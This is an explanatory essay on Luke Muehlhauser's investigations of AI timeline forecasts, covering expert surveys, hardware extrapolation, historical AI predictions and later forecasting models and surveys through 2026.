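# Luke Muehlhauser's investigations of past AI forecasts and long-range forecasting

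## The questions Muehlhauser asked and the 2013 essay

Luke Muehlhauser is a researcher and grantmaker in AI governance. Between 2013 and 2019 he published a series of investigations into when AI will match human abilities and how far anyone can trust forecasts about events decades away. The first was a short essay, "When Will AI Be Created?" (2013). In 2015 he published a review of the evidence on timing, in 2016 a study of earlier generations' predictions about AI, and in 2019 a report on long-range forecasting. He wrote the essay as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the rest at the funder Open Philanthropy.

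Muehlhauser tried to estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. HLMI is defined by what machines can do, regardless of how they do it. Around 2013, writers more often used "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for roughly the same thing. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some such level, ideally with probabilities for different years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) defined long-range forecasts as those looking at least ten years ahead.

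### Two organisations with distant plans

MIRI is a research institute in Berkeley, California, that works on keeping very capable AI safe. Muehlhauser ran it from 2011 to 2015. During those years, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute shifted from public outreach towards mathematical research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

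Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, as a research analyst in 2015. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Muehlhauser is now its managing director for AI governance and international policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July 2026 that Watney was taking over the American AI policy portfolio, which Muehlhauser had also held.

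Both organizations spend money now on an event whose date nobody knows, and what they should fund depends on that date. Muehlhauser gave an example in *Recent MIRI workshop results?*, a 2013 thread on the discussion site LessWrong. He supposed that if MIRI had believed a year and a half earlier that AI would arrive around 2025, it would have dropped its longer-term investments, including its work on forecasting. It would have argued for urgency to every wealthy person it knew, hired the best mathematicians willing to work on Friendly AI, and done almost nothing else.

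At the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser began looking into the record of past forecasts to inform long-term philanthropic investment and "hits-based giving", which means funding many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few large successes. He explained this purpose in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

### "When Will AI Be Created?"

MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, published on 15 May 2013, opens with forecasts from several journalists who had been writing about smart machines that week. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected AI as smart as humans by 2040, and Karl Smith at *Forbes* and a writer at *The Economist* roughly agreed. Moshe Vardi, who edited a widely read computer science magazine, thought machines would be able to do a very large share of human work by 2045. Other informed people gave very different answers. The computer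 scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, thought AI was probably several centuries away. Muehlhauser replied that the question was harder than they had all assumed, and he went through the available forecasting methods one by one. Katja Grace, who later led the research group AI Impacts, set out his argument point by point in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 post.

The obvious method is to ask the people who build AI. Muehlhauser thought the existing surveys of little use because of who ends up answering them: someone who expects AI soon is more likely to enter the field, go to a conference about AGI and fill in a questionnaire there. Two small polls in Grace's collection give an idea of how much the choice of room matters. At AI@50, a meeting in 2006, 82% of respondents put human-level AI more than fifty years away or said never. Attendees at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median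 of 2040. (Grace guesses that many of the AI@50 respondents were not AI experts, so optimism among AGI enthusiasts may not be the whole explanation.)

Grace also made a rough check using a collection of published predictions. The AGI researchers' dates looked like the most optimistic half of the dates from AI researchers in general, and she concluded that selection probably shifts the median by a few decades at most. Some of that gap may come from AGI researchers' better understanding of their field rather than from bias. On these numbers, "little use" seems slightly too harsh. A survey that could be off by a few decades is still some evidence against a date five centuries away, though it can't settle whether 2040 or 2065 is the better estimate.

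A perfect sample would not have satisfied Muehlhauser either, because experts are bad at tasks like predicting when AI will arrive. Psychologists have studied which professions judge well and under what conditions, and the usual reference is James Shanteau's 1992 review. Experts do well when the thing they judge doesn't change, when the task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts and check them objectively. Livestock judges work under conditions like these, while stockbrokers mostly do not. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied this research to AI prediction, and Grace agrees that the conditions for predicting AI are mostly unfavorable. Human-level AI arrives only once, and nobody forecasting it in 2013 had received feedback on a similar forecast. Grace cautions that the research does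 not show how much harder it is to predict the timing of AI than of other things, or how large the errors will be. It supports discounting expert forecasts by some unknown amount.

Weather and earthquake forecasting illustrate the point about feedback. In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, an email exchange from that summer, Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) discuss both cases, drawing on Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*. Weather forecasters find out the next day how accurate they were, and their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Researchers who tried to predict earthquakes more precisely than a simple statistical law of their frequency have generally done worse than the law.

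Drum had reached 2040 by a different method, which AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* classes as hardware extrapolation. The forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, measures how fast computing gets cheaper, and works out the year in which that much computation becomes affordable. If the brain performs *R* times as much computation as a given sum buys today, and the amount that sum buys doubles every *d* years, the wait is *d* × log₂*R* years. Because of the logarithm, a large error in the estimate for the brain changes the date only moderately. With a doubling time of eighteen months, an error of a factor of a thousand moves the date by about fifteen years.

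That is reassuring about hardware, but the formula has no term for software, which AI also needs and which Muehlhauser considered a substantial bottleneck. Forecasters who rely on hardware have to estimate the software delay separately, and chip prices don't help them do so. In 2012, Marcus Hutter arrived at a date in the 2030s by assuming that software would not lag far behind, while in 1988 David Waltz thought it might take another twenty years after the hardware was ready.

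Muehlhauser saw two obstacles to extrapolating software progress instead. Software often improves in jumps, and it is hard to design a measure of it that tracks the thing one cares about. Later events mostly support him on the jumps. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, writes that hardly anyone predicted how neural network performance would develop from about 2012, and that most AI experts didn't either. But this doesn't fully vindicate Muehlhauser's argument. By Aaronson's account, the gains came from scaling the networks up, which takes computing power, so the people who focused on hardware trends were tracking something relevant.

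Finally, events could break any trend. Muehlhauser named four that would slow AI down:

- an end to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip and, with it, in computing per dollar
- depletion of the "low-hanging fruit", the discoveries that are easy to make
- societal collapse
- disinclination, or reluctance to go ahead

On the other side he put breakthroughs in cognitive neuroscience, human enhancement, more funding and a change in the incentives to develop AI.

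Much of this inventory goes back to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter that Muehlhauser published with Anna Salamon in 2012. To support their first claim, that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed the "speed bumps" and "accelerators" on the way to it. The 2013 essay uses the same material to support a more modest claim, that the timing is uncertain enough to spread the probability over a wide range of dates.

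Muehlhauser therefore concluded that nobody should be confident that AI will take less than 30 years, or that it will take more than 100. This rules out near-certainty that AI will arrive before 2043 or after 2113, but little else. Someone who gave a 60% chance to AI by 2040 could accept the conclusion, and so could someone who gave 10%. It answers Drum on one side and Aaronson on the other, but an organisation trying to set a budget would want a more precise forecast.

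Muehlhauser thought forecasters could do better, and he gave four pieces of advice. They should put numbers on their predictions so that others can score them later. They should name signposts, concrete events that would show whether AI was running early or late. They should break the question into simpler parts. And they should look at aggregated forecasts, for which there is decent evidence. According to Sinick's notes on Silver, averaging experts' forecasts improves on the average individual expert by about 15–20%. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't correct an optimism that everyone in the sample shares, which was Muehlhauser's complaint about the surveys.

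### An objection on LessWrong

That summer, in *Recent MIRI workshop results?*, Muehlhauser gave his own median estimate for the arrival of AGI as about 2065, assuming no general halt to science. No published AI result had ever changed his estimate, but the 2008 financial crisis had, because it lowered the economic growth he expected. He recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had a median of around 2035.

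One commenter, an AI developer who expected AGI by about 2025, found this "startling and disturbing" and responded to each of the four events that could slow progress. On Moore's law, the commenter granted that software for parallel chips is harder to write, but expected the tools to catch up and computing per dollar to keep growing until it reached physical limits that were still far off. On low-hanging fruit, the commenter argued that better hardware brings harder problems within reach, and that chess, a hard research problem in the 1980s, would be an easy one now. The commenter thought that only a total, global collapse would stop a lone programmer in a basement. On disinclination, the commenter asked for an example of an industry that had seen a revolution coming and ignored it because its existing products were good enough.

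The reply on Moore's law is the best of these. Muehlhauser answered with a paper on "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off because of power limits. The commenter responded that papers announcing a limit to Moore's law mostly spur engineers to find a way round it, for instance by stacking circuits in three dimensions. Neural networks have since turned out to train very well on many chips working in parallel, which supports the commenter's view.

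The point about fruit depends on the point about Moore's law, because hardware brings more fruit within reach only while it keeps improving. The reply on disinclination seems to overlook that Muehlhauser and Salamon included active prevention under that heading. Entrepreneurs may be eager even if governments or the public would try to stop them.

Even if all four replies succeed, they make late dates less likely without establishing an early one. For an early date, the commenter relied on a project-planning estimate for OpenCog, an AGI design that was then largely unbuilt and that Muehlhauser thought unpromising. The rapid progress of the following years came from neural networks. The commenter also accused Muehlhauser of distrusting expert opinion and then picking its midpoint. The suspicion is reasonable, but most of the survey medians that Grace later collected fall between 2030 and 2050,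 so 2065 was later than most of them.

### Sinick's study of old plans

Aaronson had asked how anyone could act on the danger of unfriendly AI when people understood AI so poorly. Soon after the essay, Muehlhauser asked him whether he would still object if he held roughly the essay's view of when AI would arrive. Aaronson said no, because if he saw any significant chance of AI within a few decades, his views about today's most pressing tasks would almost certainly be different.

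Muehlhauser wanted to answer a harder question, which was whether anyone can know now what to do about AI if it is fairly likely to arrive in the second half of the century. In June 2013 he asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look at historical attempts to plan for future decades. If such attempts had usually failed or backfired, that would count against MIRI's narrowly targeted mathematics and in favour of broad improvements, such as better decision-making institutions.

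Three of the first cases came from a paragraph that Muehlhauser and Salamon had cut from their 2012 chapter because they had no time to check it. They had meant the cases as examples of people reasoning usefully about the future.

Leo Szilard kept his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis. Sinick thought this hardly counted as a forecast, since the destructive potential was obvious and Szilard was a Jewish refugee from the Nazi regime. Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear plant safety estimated one core damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 years of operation, though in a type of reactor the study had not covered. The study ran to 21 volumes and contained so many small predictions that an admirer could always find a few good ones to cite.

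Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who modelled global warming in 1896, came out best. His equation relating temperature to carbon dioxide is still in use. But MIRI noted in its summary of the initial findings that he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and that he expected warming to benefit humanity. Acting on his advice would therefore have meant burning more fossil fuels.

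Sinick dismissed *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resource depletion, within a week, largely because its authors were about thirty or younger and because it seemed to ignore the possibility of substituting one resource for another. He declared the case closed, but Muehlhauser objected that they still had not established whether the analysis was wrong. Two weeks later Sinick had read most of the book and changed his mind. The book discussed substitution at length, and its core claim was conditional: society would probably collapse by 2100 if exponential growth in resource use continued. Both critics and defenders had misdescribed it, which suggests that any tally of past forecasts based on their reputations may be unreliable.

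The mathematician Norbert Wiener feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression. Sinick wrote up the case in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* and judged Wiener naive about how markets adjust and slow to update on new evidence. When a reader asked what evidence Wiener had failed to update on, Sinick admitted that he no longer remembered and might not have had good reasons for the claim.

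Other cases were inconclusive. Sinick could not determine whether China's one-child policy had done more good than harm, and he found no documents to support a story that a think tank with Ford Foundation money had helped India recover from its 1991 crisis. MIRI published after only a few cases, to get feedback, and drew no confident conclusions.

Some of the feedback concerned selection bias. One reader suggested choosing a domain in advance and studying every long-term prediction in it, or taking, say, the first hundred studies from a database search. The concern is fair, but selection affects the cases differently. Muehlhauser and Salamon had picked Szilard, Rasmussen and Arrhenius as successes, and only Arrhenius held up even partly, so the way those three were selected makes the result look more discouraging. That reasoning does not apply to the other two. Muehlhauser proposed *The Limits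 to Growth* because people often described it as a failed prophecy while some academics thought its failures overblown, and Sinick picked Wiener while going through a post by Kaj Sotala on ethically concerned scientists. The discussion also raised a problem that better sampling would not solve. People sometimes heed a warning and avert the disaster, which makes the forecast look like a failure.

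## Expert surveys and hardware trends in the 2015 review

Muehlhauser returned to the question in October 2015, when Open Philanthropy was investigating the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know what the evidence showed about timing. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) gave a short answer, which he revised three times in 2016. He did no literature search because he had followed the small field of HLMI forecasting since 2011 and felt he already knew where to find the best recent work, most of it by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano at AI Impacts. As he acknowledges, the review therefore relies heavily on one group's collection of surveys and estimates.

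### Putting numbers on HLMI

The term HLMI comes from a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about machines that could do "most human professions", and later thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant. Muehlhauser filled the gap with four numbers. A machine counts as HLMI if it can do the following:

- handle 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists
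- perform each at least as well as the median person paid to do it
- learn each with no more than six months of training
- cost at most 10,000 times as much as that person

The cost limit is very loose. A machine that replaces a worker paid $50 an hour could cost $500,000 an hour and still qualify. Suppose the machine instead had to cost no more than the worker, with the rest of the definition unchanged. If the whole cost is computing, and the price of computing halves every eighteen months, a machine that barely met the old limit would need log₂10,000, or about 13.3, halvings to meet the new one. That would take twenty years, though better algorithms would shorten the wait. Lowering the share of occupations from 95% to 70% would make the date earlier, because machines would no longer have to do the hardest quarter of the list.

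Muehlhauser thought the right definition depends on its purpose. For effects on the job market, he suggested a machine that can do 70% of occupations at human cost after twelve months of training. Someone worried about losing control of AI might consider only jobs like AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker at any price. He also pointed out that by the time a machine masters the last occupation it needs, it will probably be far better than people at many of the others. People who publish forecasts rarely specify which milestone they mean, so two who disagree by thirty years may only be using different definitions.

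### Whom to ask

Muehlhauser set aside nearly all the existing surveys. Most had respondents who were mostly not AI scientists, were mostly HLMI enthusiasts, or were selected by some accident such as attending a particular conference. He accepted only Müller and Bostrom's "TOP100" group, the hundred most cited living authors in AI, whom they emailed in May 2013. Assuming that science continued without major disruption, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

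Only 29 of the hundred replied, and they disagreed widely. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years. Some of this spread comes from the form, which allowed any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pull the mean far above the median. To check whether optimists had been more likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 non-respondents to answer. Two did, and both gave dates earlier than the group's mean and median. Muehlhauser counted this as some evidence against a bias towards early dates, but two answers are too few to show much.

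The groups that he filtered out are a better check. Müller and Bostrom put the same question to people at two conferences on AGI, whose median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The median was 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of the Greek association for AI. (The Greek association admits only published AI researchers, so it arguably passes Muehlhauser's filters too, but only about a tenth of its members replied.) The median at the AGI conferences was therefore ten years earlier than the median among the most cited scientists, a small difference compared with the disagreement within either group.

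### Always thirty years away?

Muehlhauser also worried that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may just say "10 to 50 years", a problem that better sampling would not fix. Anything under ten years seems too soon when nobody can see a path to the technology, and anything over fifty seems overconfident unless one has a specific obstacle in mind. Looking at Grace's chart of surveys and individual predictions, he judged by eye that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, which is roughly what one would see if the dates contained no information. He suggested checking whether forecasts of intercontinental missiles, space flight and self-driving cars had followed the same pattern, and he wanted someone to repeat the TOP100 survey every three to five years.

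Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with the same group, but Grace and various colleagues surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), had 2,778 respondents and appears to be the latest large survey to ask AI researchers when they expect HLMI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), but asked about their attitudes.

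Grace and colleagues use a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fit a probability curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The average reached 50% in 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The date barely changed over the six years between the first two surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the little more than a year before the third, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

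Forecast dates slipped at times, but not steadily by a year per year. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a report on a 2019 survey, found no significant overall change since 2016, but the forecast from people who answered both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076.

The idea that researchers habitually say "10 to 50 years" is harder to dismiss, since the three surveys put HLMI about 45, 37 and 24 years away, all within that range. However, Grace and colleagues also asked a different subset of researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2116, so researchers are evidently willing to name a date 93 years away.

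But that answer raises another problem for the surveys. A machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every occupation, or come close, yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The format of the question also affected the answers. Respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI was 50% likely put it 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34 years. Müller and Bostrom used only the first format, so the closest match to their TOP100 date of 2050 is a date of about 2040.

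The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 for a different milestone, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and if so, expected this in 2050. This milestone is stricter than Muehlhauser's on skill and cost but easier because it leaves out physical work, so its date isn't directly comparable with the others.

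### What hardware trends can tell

Muehlhauser also looked at trends, partly because Mullins's study of old technology forecasts suggested that forecasts based on quantitative trends are more accurate than expert forecasts. The best-measured trend was the price of computing, which forecasters combined with an estimate of the brain's computation, as Drum had.

AI Impacts compared this with wages, reasoning that a machine can compete with a person once a brain's worth of computing costs no more per hour than the person earns. By a method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, that much computing already cost about $3 an hour in 2015. Under assumptions from a workshop on whole brain emulation (the detailed simulation of a brain in software), a machine might compete with someone earning $100 an hour in 12, 28 or 40 years, which would be 2027, 2043 or 2055.

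The $3 figure is below the American minimum wage, so if hardware were all that mattered, machines should already have been undercutting people at nearly every job. They weren't, so either the brain does much more computation than the method assumes, or machines lacked something other than hardware.

Muehlhauser had several reasons to doubt both. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, enough to move the date by decades. The brain also works quite differently from today's computers, so counting operations per second may be a poor way to compare them. Better algorithms and more hardware can each make up for a lack of the other, so no fixed amount of computing marks the arrival of HLMI.

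Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had talked to shared his 2013 view that software was the bottleneck. As an example, he said that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others. Whenever he had seen forecasters add a delay for software, its length seemed to be based on intuition. In the April 2016 version, he added that operations per second don't capture many of the advances that could matter most, such as better algorithms, and that he saw no clear way to extrapolate those advances.

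Muehlhauser grew more sceptical of hardware extrapolation between the two versions of his review. In the original, from October 2015, he called it "interesting" that these extrapolations agreed so closely with expert opinion. In the April version, he called it only "a bit interesting" and put very little weight on the method. He explained in both versions that the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made their extrapolations famous years before and many of the surveyed experts may have been repeating them.

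### Gut feelings and missing models

Forecasters often estimate the earliest that HLMI could arrive by listing what current systems can't do and guessing the shortest time in which anyone could fix it. Muehlhauser's example was a person who notes that AI can't yet beat all the old Atari games, guesses that it will take at least fifteen years to match people on every PlayStation 3 game, and concludes that HLMI is even further off. He had not seen anyone support such a bound with much more than intuition. He admitted that he reasoned partly this way when he "confidently" predicted no HLMI within ten years.

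Muehlhauser complained more broadly that almost no forecaster had published enough reasoning for a critic to identify which number they disagreed with. In conversation, he could sometimes change someone's mind about one part of their argument, such as how much to make of AI's past failures, but they rarely changed their forecast date. He suspected that their dates had never come from their arguments, and that the same might be true of his own forecast.

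### Ten to 120 years

Muehlhauser concluded that we know "very little" about when HLMI will arrive. Surveys and hardware trends weakly suggested it would come sometime in the 21st century, and his own 70% interval was something like 10 to 120 years, or 2025 to 2135. He called the estimate unstable, because if he forgot it and someone asked him again, he might just as easily say 15 to 90 years, or 10 to 150.

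He didn't say how he divided the other 30%. If he split it evenly, he gave HLMI about a 15% chance of arriving before late 2025, so he was roughly 85% sure of his confident prediction.

The ten years ended in October 2025, and Muehlhauser's prediction was right. That month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%, so it wasn't matching the median worker in 95% of occupations. Muehlhauser's definition would have allowed vastly more spending per project, but no amount of computing would have let a 2025 model do a plumber's job.

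The margin was much narrower than the 2.5% suggests. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two equally skilled people would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so 41.3% may be fairly close to parity on these projects. It still isn't HLMI as Muehlhauser defined it, because the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver through a computer, while the official list of occupations includes nurses, electricians and cooks. Holding down a job also involves more than finishing well-specified projects.

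Progress on software tasks has been similarly fast. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026, when the horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how long it would be by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

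One correct prediction can't show whether 85% was the right level of confidence for the interval. Someone who had said "50 to 200 years" in 2015 would have passed the same test.

### Models that others could inspect

Open Philanthropy later produced the kind of explicit reasoning that Muehlhauser had found missing. Its reports mostly concern a different milestone from HLMI, "transformative AI", which is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarises them in *AI Timelines*.

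Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors", also used the brain as a reference point, but it estimated the cost of *training* a brain-sized model to perform the hardest tasks people do. Older extrapolations had mostly estimated the cost of running one. Cotra used several reference points, or anchors, including the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, and gave most weight to estimates for training a brain-sized neural network. Karnofsky summarizes the result as a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

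Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive without using evidence about the brain. Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how many researchers and how much computation they had used, and that they had not yet succeeded. Under Laplace's rule, the textbook tool for such problems, the chance of success on the next try after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as one try, the rule gives about an 18% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. That is probably too high, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson's central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

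Karnofsky read the report mainly as a reason not to be surprised if AI came soon, because the field is young and investment is rising fast. Outside academics reviewed both reports, and Open Philanthropy published the reviews.

Critics could now say which part of a forecast they rejected. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay against brain-based forecasts, Carl Shulman defended giving the most importance to computing power. He argued that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while human research effort had grown by only a few, and that on plausible estimates hardware accounted for more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy did not see how this justified the anchor with the most weight. She applied Muehlhauser's earlier point about software to that specific input, arguing that modern algorithms might not produce brain-level performance in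 a brain-sized network and that future algorithms might need a completely different amount of computation.

Christiano offered some evidence from chess. Modern algorithms would have cut the spending on computing needed to win the 1995 computer championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of more than 1,000, which favours Shulman. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs hardly improve when they get more computing. HLMI is beyond any existing program, so the second comparison seems more relevant, and I would count it as support for Kosoy.

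Some forecasters have since stopped using the brain as a reference point and instead extrapolate from what AI can already do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a model that they first based on METR's time horizons. They admit that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

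In August 2026 the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 AI would be good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected such a system in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That milestone is much narrower than HLMI, and the expected date moved so far in three months that it may move again. Still, a change in one input changed the forecast, which Muehlhauser had rarely seen in 2015.

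## How AI was predicted from the 1950s onward

Open Philanthropy had also encountered the view that researchers have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether the history supports this view. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and read many predictions in context in their original sources. He calls this short study incomplete and non-systematic. He found only one period, from about 1956 to 1973, in which prominent researchers expected HLMI within a few decades, and he thinks people often exaggerate the optimism of even that period.

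### The early optimists

Some of the optimism was real. I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided anyone built one within a century. That put it at about 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989. Good expected such a machine to design better ones until people no longer needed to work. In 1962 he guessed that this "explosion" would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, plus or minus ten years, and even 2004 was too early.

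Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Chess mattered because some early researchers believed that whatever makes a great chess player is the core of human intelligence. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

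Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant HLMI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

This reading seems too generous. Comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people can be worse than machines at everything and still find work where the machines' lead is smallest. Under Muehlhauser's own 2015 definition, a machine can count as HLMI even if it costs thousands of times a person's wage. The context shows that Simon didn't expect everyone to be out of work by 1980, but his claim about what machines would technically be able to do is as bold as its critics say.

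Another often-quoted prediction comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

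Minsky later said he had agreed at the time with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981, so it doesn't settle what he believed in 1970.

### A survey from 1972

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, reported it in 1973, so briefly that Müller and Bostrom could fit all his details into one quotation. The question was when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

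The fifty years ended in 2022 without HLMI, so the largest group was right and nearly six in ten respondents were wrong. However, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the survey apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so anyone who expected HLMI in 30 years could not say so.

Even so, these researchers were much less optimistic than the people whose predictions became famous. Their median answer was fifty years, further out than the median in most surveys since 2005. AI Impacts compared this with the six public predictions from before 1980 in its collection, all of which put AI less than 30 years away. The comparison supports Muehlhauser's suspicion that sceptical scientists had less reason to write about timing, so a historian who relies on quotations will mostly find the optimists.

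### The boom in expert systems

Historians disagree about when the first "AI winter", or slump in funding and interest, began. Some date it to about 1973, when the American military research agency DARPA cut its AI funding and a critical report by James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field at the time, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". But the histories Muehlhauser read all agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realized how hard HLMI would be.

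Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One configured customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mostly about making money from narrow programs. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was close to genuine intelligence, but went on to describe how even simple programs struggled. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the excitement, because they feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster.

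He also points out that the MIRI predictions dataset, a collection of published AI forecasts, has only three individual forecasts of HLMI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolate computing power and have little to do with expert systems. This is weaker evidence than the 1984 panel, since Muehlhauser thinks the dataset omits many forecasts.

### Sixty-five forecasts and a spreadsheet error

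MIRI had commissioned two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search the literature for predictions. AI Impacts (2015) later removed some entries and reinterpreted the rest in a common format. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in the cleaned collection by who had made them:

| Source of the forecast | Number |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s | 18 |
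| People interviewed by Alexander Kruel in 2011–2012 | 23 |
| Others | 19 |

The study gives 29 for the last group, which must be a mistake, because the other three groups leave only 19 of the total of 65. Muehlhauser's statement that those three groups make up about 70% of the collection also fits 19.

Kruel, a transhumanist blogger, interviewed a varied group of people, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the later DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But he asked them much the same questions within about a year, so their answers are closer to one survey than to 23 separate pieces of evidence about how forecasts changed over time. The 1990s futurists knew each other and discussed AI on the same mailing lists. One of them, Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site MIRI had created. The searchers may have found the forecasts that were easiest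 for them to find. Muehlhauser came across several more while reading for his study, and he suspects that searchers from the machine learning community would have collected a quite different set.

Armstrong and Sotala had drawn strong conclusions from an earlier version of this dataset, which had 95 dated predictions. They reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, and that both favoured dates 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

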